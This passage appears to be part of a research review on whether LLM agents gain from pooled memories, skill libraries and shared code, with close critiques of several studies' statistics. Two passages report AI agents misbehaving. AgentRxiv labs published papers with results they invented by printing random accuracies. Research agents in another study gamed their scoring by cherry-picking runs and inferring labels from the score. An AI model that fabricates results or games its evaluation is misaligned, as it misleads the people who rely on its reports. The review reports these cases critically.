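| The best peer's trace | 55.4 | +27.2 |

Giving agents the best peer's trace, a record of how the best-scoring other agent played, nearly doubled their average score. Giving them the full history helped much less, although it should contain the same trace. The extra records seem to have distracted the agents or given them worse strategies to copy. An agent that could reliably find the best record and ignore the rest should have done about as well with the full history.

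The averages hide large differences in how the same material affected different agents. DeepSeek's score fell 44%, from 15.5 with no history to 8.7 with full history. The other four agents' average score rose 47%, from 31.4 to 46.1.

DeepSeek's drop is also hard to reconcile with the main result, in which it was one of the two agents that gained from the group's histories. The two comparisons use different baselines, an agent that could read its own history in the main experiment and an agent that could read no history here. Both results could hold if DeepSeek's own history hurt its score even more than the group's did. But it may be more likely that scores vary a lot between runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

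DeepSeek also had the least room for reading. The program began trimming its context, the text the model can use when it responds, at 96,000 tokens, compared with 224,000 for Doubao, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, and just over a million for Gemini. Five agents' full histories may have pushed out material that DeepSeek needed.

In the abstract, Pan and colleagues write that filtered traces and reflective summaries "often outperform raw logs". The table supports this for filtered traces, but summaries average 5.6 points below full history. Both can be true, because summaries could beat full history for several agents and do much worse for one or two. A 5.6-point gap in a five-agent average is 28 points in total, which could all come from one agent. Still, these averages don't support giving a mixed group summaries instead of full histories.

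These results also don't show how well summaries work in general. GPT-5.4, which wrote the summaries, could read at most 60,000 characters of records, with no more than 10,000 from any one section. A DrugWars game can run to 500 actions, so if a section covers one agent's game, the longest games get only 20 characters per action, hardly enough for a price and a quantity. The summary then had to fit in 2,500 tokens and replaced everything else from earlier rounds. A summariser that had read the whole record might have done much better.

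The strangest result is that agents that could read a leaderboard, which gives scores but not methods, did better on average than agents with everyone's full history. Perhaps they abandoned a poor strategy when they saw that a much higher score was possible, or the scores may just be very noisy. The case for passing on the best trace is stronger, because it beat full history by 16.8 points and there is an obvious reason why it would.

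Results from other games also suggest that no format is always best. *S3Gym* compared raw interaction history, summarised memory and further model training in seven text games. The improvement depended heavily on the game and often failed to transfer.

### Narrow exploration and the skill of filtering

Pan and colleagues explain their results in two parts. First, peers help agents whose own exploration is narrow. An agent that settles early on a mediocre strategy keeps producing records of that strategy, so it learns little from more solo attempts, but a peer's record can show it something new. Second, picking out useful lessons from other agents' records is a separate skill from being good at the task.

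There is some independent evidence that agents get stuck like this. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared language-model agents with college students in unfamiliar games. The agents' consecutive action sequences were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the students. After a worse episode, the students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, and the agents 22% of the time. But these students were the top three of the 21 to 30 who played each game, so part of the difference could come from picking the best players. To explain SAGE's results, narrow exploration also has to differ between agents, so it is not enough that agents in general explore less than people.

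A longer study gives the explanation less support. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents revised their own skill files over 49 rounds, and some could also see their peers' skills. All of them learned from the same 100 examples and were tested on 200 held-out ones. When learning computation was equal, seeing peers gave neither of the two models a clear accuracy advantage, although it changed how fast they improved and how much they spent. Each agent could try a skill on all 100 examples in every round, so its peers had no extra data to offer, and the coverage model predicts no gain in that case. But if agents often got stuck on poor strategies, a peer's better skill should still have helped.

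SAGE's results also have a statistical problem, because Pan and colleagues use the same solo runs to identify which agent is strongest and which ones plateau, and as the baseline for measuring the benefit of sharing. An agent that was lucky in its solo runs will look strong and appear to lose from sharing, while an unlucky one will look stuck and appear to gain. Noise alone can therefore make sharing seem to help weak agents and hurt strong ones, though the confidence intervals make it unlikely that noise explains all of the pattern. A cleaner test would use one set of solo runs to measure how widely each agent explores and a different set to measure how much it gains from peers.

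The claim about filtering has better support, mainly from the gap between full history and the best peer's trace. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which filtering was easy because agents could see from test scores which of their teammates' results were worth building on. Four agents worked together to further train a language model, and the tests scored every version they produced. From hour 21 on, each new best version either merged models from several agents or came from training such a merge. But the study had no comparison group of agents working alone, and the teammates combined model weights as well as reading each other's notes.

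It is much less certain that filtering is separate from task strength. The main evidence in SAGE is that Kimi, the best solo learner, gained nothing from its peers, but Kimi could have been excellent at filtering and still lost by giving up its own attempts. *CATArena* (2025), a tournament for coding agents by Pan, Zhu and others, found that the ability to improve over repeated rounds is distinct from the ability to write good code in one go. But improving over rounds includes learning from one's own mistakes, so it isn't the same as filtering. With only five agents, even a correlation of 0.85 between task strength and filtering would not be statistically significant, so SAGE could have missed a close link between them.

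### What longer runs and larger histories might change

Reading a better player's record can raise a weak agent's score a lot by showing it a better strategy, but the agent can only learn that strategy once. When everyone has copied it, the group gains nothing more from sharing until someone finds a better one. The "significant breakthroughs" that Pan and colleagues report for agents that had plateaued could be jumps of this kind. Gains compound only if each new strategy helps the group find the next one, and in a short run that is hard to distinguish from a single round of catching up.

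Histories in SAGE were also small enough for agents to read more or less directly. After hundreds of rounds, or with hundreds of contributors, the records would no longer fit in context. Agents would then have to search a large store, and the search might miss the best record. The large advantage of the best peer's trace suggests that which record they find would matter a great deal. In DrugWars the final cash balance shows which record is best, but many real tasks have no score like that.

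All five agents also came from different model families, which probably made sharing more likely to help. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tested a method in which agents try out their peers to learn what each is good at. When the agents were five copies of one small model solving a set of maths problems, the method did little better than a random baseline, although there could still be modest gains in accuracy. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model might therefore gain less per attempt from pooling than SAGE's mixed group did.

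The agents repeated the same research task or the same game, so SAGE doesn't test whether what they learned from each other helps with other tasks. They also built little that others could extend, whereas in systems such as *Group-Evolving Agents* a group of coding agents shares experience as it evolves. A trading record mostly gives the next agent something to imitate, and the gains from imitation may be limited in a 30-day game.

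## Reported scaling laws for experience, and where the curves flatten

SAGE's runs were too short to show how a store behaves as it gets large. The longest growth curves come from stores with a single writer, and some researchers claim that their curves follow a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the amount of some resource. The best-known scaling laws come from model training, where prediction error falls steadily as models, data and computing power grow. A scaling law for experience would let a company estimate, before collecting its next million trajectories, how much they would improve performance.

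*Experience Scaling* (2025) proposed treating experience as a resource to scale in this way. In one experiment, 80% of a set of high-school biology questions went into the store and the other 20% were used for testing. A store of lessons that a model had refined from past questions outperformed having no store by 4.6% and a store of unrefined records by 3%. This is evidence that refined experience helps on new questions, but the experiment did not compare stores of different sizes.

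### How FLEX builds and reads its library

Two months later, *FLEX* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) claimed "a clear scaling law of experiential growth". The system learns from training problems with known answers. For each problem, one model (the actor) writes several solutions, and another (the critic) checks them against the correct answer. If a solution is wrong, the critic works out why and turns the diagnosis into general advice. The actor tries again with that advice until it succeeds or reaches the limit on attempts.

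An updater then discards exact duplicates, merges lessons that resemble existing entries, and adds the rest. Lessons from successes go into a "golden" zone and lessons from failures into a "warning" zone. In the full version, the library also has three levels: general principles, methods, and specific facts or examples.

The agent reads the library by calling it as a tool. It starts with the principles, then moves to methods and examples, typically picking five entries at each level. It can also go back for more while working on a problem. The agent judges which entries fit its current reasoning, whereas most of the systems described so far select entries by comparing embeddings.

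On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15 without a library and 19 with one built from 49 older problems. This test used only one library size, so the claimed scaling law is based instead on GSM8K, a large set of school maths problems.

### Can five points establish a power law?

Cai and colleagues ran their system through the GSM8K training problems five times, using a simpler library without levels. Accuracy on those problems rose from 81.2% to 94.2% as the library grew from 1,001 to 1,904 entries. They describe this as "a strong power-law relationship", but give no equation or exponent.

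In a power law, each doubling of the library would multiply the error rate by the same factor. A power law drawn through the first and last points has error proportional to *n*^(−1.8), where *n* is the number of entries, so doubling the library would cut errors by 72%. But other formulas pass through the same two points. The library had 1,577 entries after the second pass, and twice its final size would be 3,808. Here is what four formulas predict for those sizes:

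| Formula through the first and last points | Accuracy at 1,577 entries | Accuracy at 3,808 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 89.5% | Over 100% |
| Power law in accuracy | 90.2% | Over 100% |
| Exponential fall in errors | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| Power law in errors | 91.8% | 98.4% |

The four formulas differ by little more than two percentage points at the second pass. Two of them predict impossible scores soon after the data end, and the other two must flatten because accuracy is already so close to 100%. Five data points spanning less than one doubling of library size can show that accuracy rose with library size, but not which formula it follows or whether that formula would hold for a library ten times as large.

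The library's growth also slowed, which the horizontal axis doesn't show. Each pass covers the same problems, but the first added 1,001 entries, the second 576, the third and fourth together 263, and the fifth 64. Even if every further pass added another 64, the library would need about 30 more passes to double. The additions were largest in the first pass and then shrank, as in the coverage example. Cai and colleagues call this growth "logistic-like", although logistic growth normally starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again.

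The curve for held-out problems matters more and is much flatter, with accuracy rising from 81.3% to 83.3% over the same five passes. Training and held-out accuracy started out almost equal, but the library removed 69% of the errors on training problems and only 11% on held-out ones. Most of what the library gained after the first pass seems to have been specific to the problems that produced it.

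Whether the held-out gains grew or shrank depends on the baseline. The more appropriate baseline is 78.5%, the score of GPT-3.5 running as an agent without a library, because the agent with the library also works in a loop and calls tools. Measured from there, the first 1,001 entries added 2.8 points and the next 903 added 2.0. Cai and colleagues instead compare the curve with 80.8%, the score of GPT-3.5 answering directly. On that basis, the first 1,001 entries added half a point and the next 903 added 2.0, so the gains appear to compound. Neither comparison is precise, since two points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about 26 answers.

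### One model using another's library

Cai and colleagues also gave one model's library to another, which they call inheritance. Their largest test of this used 100 chemistry problems in which the model had to work out which ingredients would produce a given molecule.

| Model answering | No library | GPT-5's library | Gemini 2.5 Pro's library | Claude Sonnet 4.5's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
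| GPT-5 | 12% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 28% | 30% | 30% |

Every library helped every model, raising the average score from 15.7% to 21.3% whether the library was the model's own or another model's. Individual differences of a few points mean little with 100 problems, but the averages fit the EpiCon result that an agent can benefit about as much from another system's experience as from its own.

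On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 66.7% both with its own library and with Claude Sonnet 4's. A tie at 20 problems out of 30 is too little evidence for Cai and colleagues' claim that this "proves" the lessons are general strategies that don't depend on the model, although the wider pattern does suggest that lessons transfer between models. None of these tests combined two libraries, so they don't show whether adding a second contributor's lessons would help.

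### Repeated passes over the same bugs

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, ran an agent for up to 15 passes, which makes their curves the longest of this kind. After each task, the agent stores what the user wanted, a condensed version of the steps it took, and a summary of the attempt. Each record also has a set of values that estimate how useful it is to reuse. When the agent reuses a record, the system updates each value *Q* with the new reward *r*:

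*Q* ← (1 − *αc*)*Q* + *αcr*

Here *α* is a learning rate and *c* is the judge's confidence in the reward. A record that keeps leading to good results rises in the ranking, and an uncertain verdict changes its rank only a little. The search also favours records from similar tasks and gives a bonus to records the agent has rarely tried.

Nie and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and on OpenRCA, in which the agent must find the cause of a failure in a computer system. Every pass covered the same tasks. They report the first and best scores but not the last. They describe the curves as rising throughout, which would make the last score the best.

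| Benchmark and model | Passes | First score | Best score | Share of gain by pass 5 | Share at an even pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 63.0% | 82.6% | 71% | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nex 1.1 | 12 | 60.8% | 83.0% | 72% | 36% |
| OpenRCA, Qwen 3.5 | 8 | 11.9% | 29.6% | 73% | 57% |

The last column shows the share of the gain that would have come by pass 5 if every pass had helped equally. The SWE-bench and OpenRCA runs made almost the same share of their gain by pass 5, but the OpenRCA run was much shorter, so a similar share indicates only moderate slowing on OpenRCA and sharp slowing on SWE-bench.

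On SWE-bench, each pass with Qwen removed roughly 10% of the remaining failures up to the fifth pass, but only about 3% after that. The 100% limit therefore doesn't explain the slowdown, and there is no sign of compounding.

Since the tasks repeat, retries may also explain much of the rise, as with XferAgent's three passes. An agent that only reused its successful fixes and retried the other bugs would improve quickly while easy bugs remained and slowly afterwards. Nie and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 issues an agent without memory solves at least once in 15 tries, which we would need to know to tell how much more Synergy learned.

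*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) makes the related criticism that describing the shape of a fitted curve gives no standard for judging when it flattens too soon. It proposes one based on Elo, the chess rating system, for tasks in which solutions can compete. Suppose one side keeps the best of ten independent attempts and the other makes only one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with odds of 10 to 1, a difference of 400 points. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points without any learning. An agent that gains more than this is learning from its earlier attempts, and one that gains less would do better to start afresh each time. The FLEX and Synergy curves have no such standard for comparison.

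### Handing Synergy's experience to a fresh agent

Nie and colleagues also gave a new copy of the agent experience from runs it had taken no part in, and tested it on the OneMillion Benchmark, a set of professional tasks in healthcare, finance, law, science and industry. The average score rose from 20.6 to 48.4, and the pass rate from 3.8% to 23.5%. The share of tasks with a negative score, meaning the agent did worse than if it had done nothing, fell from 21.3% to 3.8%.

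This is strong evidence that a new agent can use the records immediately. But the records came from the same benchmark, and Nie and colleagues don't describe any held-out tasks. They define each pass as covering the full task set, so the new agent probably had records of the same tasks it faced.

Scores improved in all five fields, by 22 to 33 points, and Nie and colleagues argue from this that the agent wasn't memorising answers. But the earlier runs also covered all five fields, so memorised answers would have helped in each. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested transfer to other benchmarks. They also tried only one bundle of experience, so we can't tell from this result whether a larger one would have helped more.

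### Flat skill libraries and a compacted one

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, attribute plateaus partly to clutter. Their web agent improves over five rounds, attempting a pool of tasks in each. GPT-4o then turns groups of similar successful attempts into skills with adjustable parameters. A new skill can call older ones, and it enters the library only if it works on another task from the same group.

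Every second round, the system compacts the library by merging equivalent skills, moving repeated steps into shared skills and deleting unused ones. It looks for changes that reduce

(total length of the skills) + (total length of past successes, rewritten using those skills)

A skill is worth keeping if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. The system also rejects any change that lowers success on a set of validation tasks. At the end of each round, it trains the agent's own model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the successful attempts.

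On the WebArena benchmark, Agent Workflow Memory and SkillWeaver, which both keep flat libraries, stopped improving near the second round. SkillRL, which has two levels of skills and also trains its model, stopped after the third. SCAFFOLD was still improving in the fifth round, when the experiment ended. By then it had 181 skills, compared with about 470 in a version without compaction. Most of the 470 were near-duplicates, such as several skills for logging in.

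The model training makes this a poor test of whether compaction prevents a plateau. The other versions that He and colleagues tried give a better idea of what mattered:

| Version | WebArena success after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Full SCAFFOLD | 42.7% |
| No compaction | 39.6% |
| Skills can't call other skills | 36.4% |
| Skill library, no model training | 34.7% |
| Model training, no skill library | 30.4% |
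| SkillWeaver | 29.1% |

Removing compaction lowered the score by 3.1 points, and removing model training lowered it by 8.0. Clutter alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the flat libraries fell so far behind. The version without model training still beat SkillWeaver by 5.6 points with the same base model, so better skills help even when the weights stay fixed. But He and colleagues report only that version's final score, so it could have improved through all five rounds or stopped improving after the second.

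The 6.3-point loss when skills couldn't call other skills is more relevant to compounding, because it measures the value of building on older entries. The average skill also became more layered, going from a depth of about 1 in the first round (skills made only of basic actions) to 2.7 in the fifth. But the model was training in both versions, so some of the benefit may come from better training examples.

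The growth curve also appears to come from the WebArena tasks the agent practised on. On websites it had never practised on, the full system succeeded on 43.5% of tasks, the version without model training on 34.0%, and SkillWeaver on 25.8%. The skills carry over to new sites, but these are final scores too, so they don't show when the gains came.

### Task variety and the turning point

*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower problem, without repeated passes or changes to the model. While a larger agent worked, a small model predicted the agent's next action, the environment's response, or both, depending on the benchmark. The system used these predictions to prepare the next step early and save time. The small model learned from completed tasks by storing common sequences of actions, similar past situations and its own wrong predictions.

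Li and colleagues recorded the larger agent's trajectories once and replayed them for every version of the memory, so the memory couldn't change the agent's behaviour. Any difference between versions therefore came from the small model's predictions. This isolates the effect of a growing memory, but better predictions make the agent faster without helping it solve more tasks.

The results varied a lot between benchmarks:

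- On ALFWorld, the simulated household chores, accuracy quickly climbed to about 40% and stayed there. Without memory it remained around 16%.
- On a set of planning puzzles, accuracy rose from about 24% to 34% in the second half of the run.
- On HotpotQA, the lead over the version without memory kept growing, and reached 7 points.
- On two sets of web tasks, memory gave a lead of 3 to 5 points throughout, with no clear upward trend.

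These are running averages, as in Agent Workflow Memory's curve, so they lag behind current performance. If the two halves of the puzzle run had the same number of steps, accuracy in the second half was about 44%, so learning was faster than the plotted line suggests. The order of the puzzles could also have affected the curve, because memory added 34 points on one type and only 6 on another.

Task variety explains much of this pattern. ALFWorld has only 13 verbs and a few types of chore, so a few dozen episodes contain most of what there is to learn. The puzzles and questions have more patterns, so new ones keep appearing for longer. In the coverage example, ten times as many equally common patterns would take ten times as long to cover.

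But greater variety doesn't always delay the plateau. The web tasks are very varied, yet their curves flattened almost immediately. To count as correct, a prediction often had to include the number that the software had given to a button or link, and these numbers change from page to page. The small model can learn a few general habits from memory early on, but it can't learn an arbitrary number on a page it hasn't seen, however much experience is stored. Where a curve flattens therefore seems to depend on how many patterns recur, and the height of the plateau on how much of the task those patterns cover.

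The order of experience also matters. On ALFWorld, overall accuracy was 42.4% when different chores were mixed and 38.0% when similar chores came in blocks. A store filled with one type of task may seem to have stopped helping when it only lacks variety.

The same reasoning applies to FLEX and Synergy. Their agents saw every training task in the first pass, so later passes could only extract more from the same tasks. That design would likely produce large early gains followed by smaller ones. A stream of new tasks might have kept the curves rising for longer, but neither study tested this.

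### A hypothesised law and a measured reversal

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more general law, in which a plateau can have several causes. It considers four resources: experience, storage space, the amount an agent can read per question, and the effort spent on writing and maintaining the store. Some error remains however large these get. The rest, for the best possible way of managing the memory, is roughly

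max(*a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ^(−*α*ⱼ))

where *x*ⱼ is the amount of resource *j*, and *a*ⱼ and *α*ⱼ are positive constants that experiments would have to determine. Taking the maximum means that the scarcest resource sets the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experience term is 0.4/√*x* and the reading term is fixed at 0.1. More experience then helps until *x* reaches 16, where both terms equal 0.1. After that the curve is flat, but it would start falling again if the agent could read more.

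The law also makes the point about variety more exact. Suppose each question needs one piece of knowledge, and the *i*th most common piece comes up in proportion to 1/*i*^*s*, with *s* greater than 1. If the store holds the *K* most common pieces, the share of questions it can't answer is proportional to 1/*K*^(*s* − 1). With *s* = 2, doubling the store halves this share. With *s* = 1.5, rare pieces come up more often, and halving the share takes a store four times as large.

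The curves that illustrate the law are synthetic, and the accompanying measurements support only part of it. On questions about long conversations, letting the model read 2,048 tokens instead of 512 raised the score by 0.9 points when the store held an eighth of the history, and by 3.8 points when it held all of it. The larger gain with the full store is a good reason to check the reading limit before concluding that a store has stopped being useful. However, these questions tested recall of facts from a conversation, which is a different problem from learning how to do a task.

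In a second experiment, Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and updates them, learned from a series of training dialogues and then answered a fixed set of 50 questions. With the accumulated memory, it scored 7.1 points higher than with a reset memory after 64 dialogues, but 10.4 points lower after 128 and 13.9 points lower after 256. Each figure is an average over three orderings of the dialogues.

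The early gain is doubtful. A second set of three runs had a higher storage limit, but the store never came near either limit, so the change made no difference to the memory. The gain after 64 dialogues averaged only 3.2 points across both sets, so the second set alone showed a small loss. The later losses appeared in both sets and are much more convincing.

The proposed law can't produce this curve on a fixed set of questions, because none of its terms increases as experience grows. The law could still be right, since it describes the best possible memory system and Mem0 may be far from the best. But a company couldn't use it to predict how an existing system will perform as its store grows. Even after periodic consolidation cut Mem0's store by about half, the final scores were worse than with no accumulated memory.

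## Agents that build on each other's papers and code

Most of the stores covered so far hold advice or records of past attempts, which a later agent reads before doing the whole task from scratch. Agents can also store the work itself, such as a program, so that the next agent starts where the last one stopped. Compounding seems most likely here, because an improvement stays in the program and later improvements build on it.

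### Hints and artifacts

In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four agents shared both artifacts and hints while trying to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. One agent cut the program from 1,187 cycles to 1,181 by moving a calculation to a less busy part of the processor. It saved the faster program with a note on why the change worked, why a similar change failed elsewhere, and what to try next. The program is an artifact, so any agent that starts from it immediately gets the six-cycle saving. The note is a hint, which can help another agent avoid a failed experiment but saves cycles only if an agent acts on it.

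To measure how much hints helped, Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and skills. It finished at 1,601 cycles, compared with 1,350 for an agent that could write them, so hints cut the final count by 16%. The original program took 147,734 cycles, so even without hints the agent made nearly all of that progress by editing its own code. Some skills contain scripts, so the 16% includes the effect of code as well as advice. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that separates the two, storing findings in one memory and documentation of existing code in another.

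When agents keep only the best version of an artifact, its score can't fall, so a rising curve is only weak evidence of compounding. The same is true of Voyager's item count.

### Forty papers about one benchmark

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a server where automated labs post papers and read earlier ones. Each lab is a team of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student and engineer. The team reviews the literature, plans and runs an experiment, and writes it up. In the main test, one lab running on OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 40 papers in a row. It was looking for prompting methods that would make a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, more accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. For each paper, the lab read five papers from arXiv, the public preprint server, and five of its own earlier papers.

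GPT-4o mini scored 70.2% without help and 78.2% with the lab's best method, which combines several lines of reasoning based on the model's confidence in each. When Schmidgall and Moor hid the earlier papers, the lab's scores stopped improving after about ten papers, at 73.4% to 73.8%.

This control is close to the direct test of compounding described earlier, because both labs produced the same number of papers and only one could read its own past work. Both curves show the best result so far, so they can rise just from taking the best of many tries. The lab without access gained 3.6 points this way, and access added another 4.4. Three more single-lab runs averaged 77.4%, so the first result wasn't just luck.

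Reading earlier papers clearly helped, but the gains didn't compound. The lab gained 6 points over its first 23 papers and at most 2 more over the remaining 17. The share of remaining errors that each paper removed also fell, from about 1% to at most 0.5%, so the 100% limit on scores doesn't explain the slowdown. The lab may still have been improving slowly when it stopped.

The lab also developed and scored its methods on the same 500 maths problems. Schmidgall and Moor then tried the best method on other benchmarks. GPT-4o mini improved from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields), from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA (medical exam questions), and from 36.4% to 38.9% on GPQA (graduate-level science). Averaged over five models, the gain was 6.0 points on MedQA, 3.6 on MMLU-Pro and 1.0 on MATH-500, while the GPQA score fell by 0.6. So the method is useful beyond the maths problems,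 but much of the gain on those problems seems specific to GPT-4o mini.

### Three labs at once

Schmidgall and Moor then ran three labs side by side, each of which could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

| Setup | Papers | Best accuracy | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, earlier papers hidden | 40 | 73.8% | Not given | Not given |
| One lab | 40 | 78.2% | $92 | 51 hours |
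| Three labs sharing papers | 120 | 79.8% | $280 | 42 to 64 hours |

The three labs beat the best of the four single-lab runs by 1.6 points, or eight problems. This slightly favours sharing, since the four separate runs probably produced more papers in total (160, if each produced 40), but a difference of eight problems could easily be luck.

Sharing saved time, however. The three labs reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single lab. The count appears to be per lab, which makes about 21 papers in total, so they learned hardly any faster per paper. At the average pace, seven papers take about 10 hours and 23 take 29, but reaching 76.2% cost around $50 either way. The ten copies of ExpeL gave much the same result. Some of the labs' work overlapped because they sometimes tested similar ideas at the same time.

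### Papers with invented results

Some of the labs' papers reported results that their experiments hadn't produced. When code failed, the repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method and left a placeholder. In other cases the agents wrote code that printed realistic accuracies generated from random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that scoring drafts encouraged this, because the system kept the drafts that a model rated highest, and better results probably earned higher ratings. Many other experiments failed because of bugs and scored about 0%.

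People checked the code and output by hand before adding any accuracy to the published curves, so the 78.2% isn't an invented number. But the labs didn't do this checking themselves, and correcting a curve doesn't remove a false paper from the server. The $92 excludes the human labour.

Both models used in AgentRxiv are now far behind current ones. AgentRxiv also shared methods mainly as written papers, so a lab that wanted to extend a method had to work from a description. Later systems share the code directly.

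### How a group of agents rewrites itself

*Group-Evolving Agents* applies this to an agent's scaffolding, the program that surrounds the model and contains its tools, prompts and workflow. Each "agent" is one version of that program. The system keeps every working version in an archive and repeats three steps.

First it selects parents. It records which of a set of coding tasks each agent solves, then measures how much that record differs from those of the four most similar agents. The average difference is the agent's novelty, and its rank depends on

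success rate × √novelty

Suppose one agent solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04, while another solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.09. Their scores are 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12 and 0.5 × √0.09 = 0.15, so the second agent ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks. The two top-ranked agents become parents.

Next, each parent shares the changes made to its scaffolding so far and one attempt at a task it hadn't solved, with the full log and outcome. Both parents read all of the pooled material. A model then suggests improvements for each parent, and the parent writes them into a copy of its own code. The two modified copies are the offspring group, and they enter the archive if they run and can do basic coding.

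The baseline followed the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, an earlier system in which one parent at a time produces one child and uses only its own experience. The group system solved 71.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and the baseline solved 56.7%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding exercises in several languages, the group system scored 88.3% and the baseline scored 68.3%.

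### Accumulation, selection or more search?

The two methods had close to equal budgets. On SWE-bench, the group system produced two new agents in each of 30 rounds, while the baseline produced one in each of 60, at an estimated cost of $13,000 per method. On Polyglot, both produced 40 agents for about $1,500. Both methods therefore chose their best agent from the same number of candidates, and more search doesn't explain the gap.

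Sharing is the most likely explanation, though the rule for choosing parents also differed. The best evidence comes from tracing nine useful tools through the archives. The best group agent had eight of them, including five that came from different parents. The best baseline agent had five, and the four it lacked were in other branches, which it couldn't read. The group therefore did accumulate artifacts. Testing a group with the same selection rule but no sharing would have shown how much of the score came from sharing.

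The size of the SWE-bench gap is uncertain because the two scores may come from different task sets. The 71.0% score is exactly 355 out of 500, but the baseline's 56.7% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 500. It does match 34 out of 60. Agents took tests of 10 and 50 tasks before the best ones moved on to all 500, so the baseline's score may come from those first 60. If so, it has a standard error of about 6 points and is probably too high, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 14 points.

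Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same kind of luck in automated searches for agent scaffolding on competition maths. The winning designs scored lower on a second evaluation, and all of them did worse than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer.

The shape of the curve is harder to interpret than the final score. The group improved fastest in the middle and late stages, which *Group-Evolving Agents* attributes to the variety that had built up in the archive. But switching to a stronger model would also speed up late improvement, even without compounding, and both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two thirds of the way through the SWE-bench run and halfway through the Polyglot run.

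The seven changes behind the best SWE-bench agent added 10, 10, 22, 10, 1, 5 and 2 points, apparently in that order. These gains total 60 points, but the score rose by only 51, so they probably come from the smaller task sets and are imprecise. Even so, they provide no evidence that later changes added more. The group may still have been improving at the end, but by small amounts.

In a separate test, the researchers put a bug into one agent's scaffolding. The group system repaired it in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 for the baseline. However, the group system paired the broken agent with a working one from the same parent group, which gave it a closely related program to compare against. An isolated agent with a backup of its last working version might do just as well. The result is good evidence for keeping working copies where agents can read them, but it does little to show that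 groups are better at finding new solutions.

### When fresh attempts do as well

Building on earlier work can use more computing power than starting afresh, even when both get the same number of attempts. An agent that extends a program has to read it first, and often reads records of other attempts too. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied three systems that repeatedly edit their best programs, and found that one edit used about as many tokens as writing six programs from scratch.

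Oved and colleagues then gave editing and fresh attempts the same number of tokens on five tasks. In 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, editing was at most 5% ahead, and in one of these it was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. This problem asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle between them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think that good programs for it leave room for a long series of improvements, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. Results from editing were still improving when the comparison ended, while those from fresh attempts had nearly levelled off, so a larger budget would probably favour editing more.

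The four agents that shared programs and notes got the program down to 1,103 cycles, compared with 1,350 for one agent. Qu and colleagues report that sharing also beat the best of four separate agents on all three tasks they tried. But these comparisons don't show that sharing made each attempt more productive, because each run continued until progress stopped. The sharing agents made 596 attempts and the lone agent made 56, so four separate agents like it would have made about 224. Sharing may have helped by giving agents more to try before they got stuck.

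Attempts that started from another agent's program set a new record 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts, and they produced two thirds of the records. Much of this could be because the leading program usually belongs to another agent, and an agent trying to beat the record has good reason to start from that program.

### Longer runs with research agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a shared forum and code store for five days, or 800 agent-hours. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days of tuning existing methods.

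This is a much harder research problem than finding a better prompt, and the result shows how much such agents have improved since AgentRxiv. It doesn't show how much sharing contributed, because Wen and colleagues report no group of agents that worked without it. They found that nine agents with no assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas, while agents that each started from a different direction improved faster and finished with better results. Agents also did better when they could browse local copies of everyone's findings than when they could only search a database.

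Some of the measured progress came from exploiting the test. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, and some cherry-picked lucky runs or worked out correct labels from changes in the score. The best method carried over to new maths and coding data, which is better evidence of real progress than the score. Another top method gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model.

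*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these runs. For nearly 12 days, 13 agents published their code, results and ideas in one shared history, linking each contribution to the work it built on. Their task was to set the weights of a small language model using 141 existing models, without any training. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Random weights scored 3.39, and a conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0.

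The agents built on each other's work to an unusual degree. The best solution descends from 145 contributions by 15 accounts, and 80% of the links between those contributions join different accounts. Its code is a chain of 73 modules, each modifying the model that the previous one returns. Compounding should have appeared here if extending artifacts were enough to produce it.

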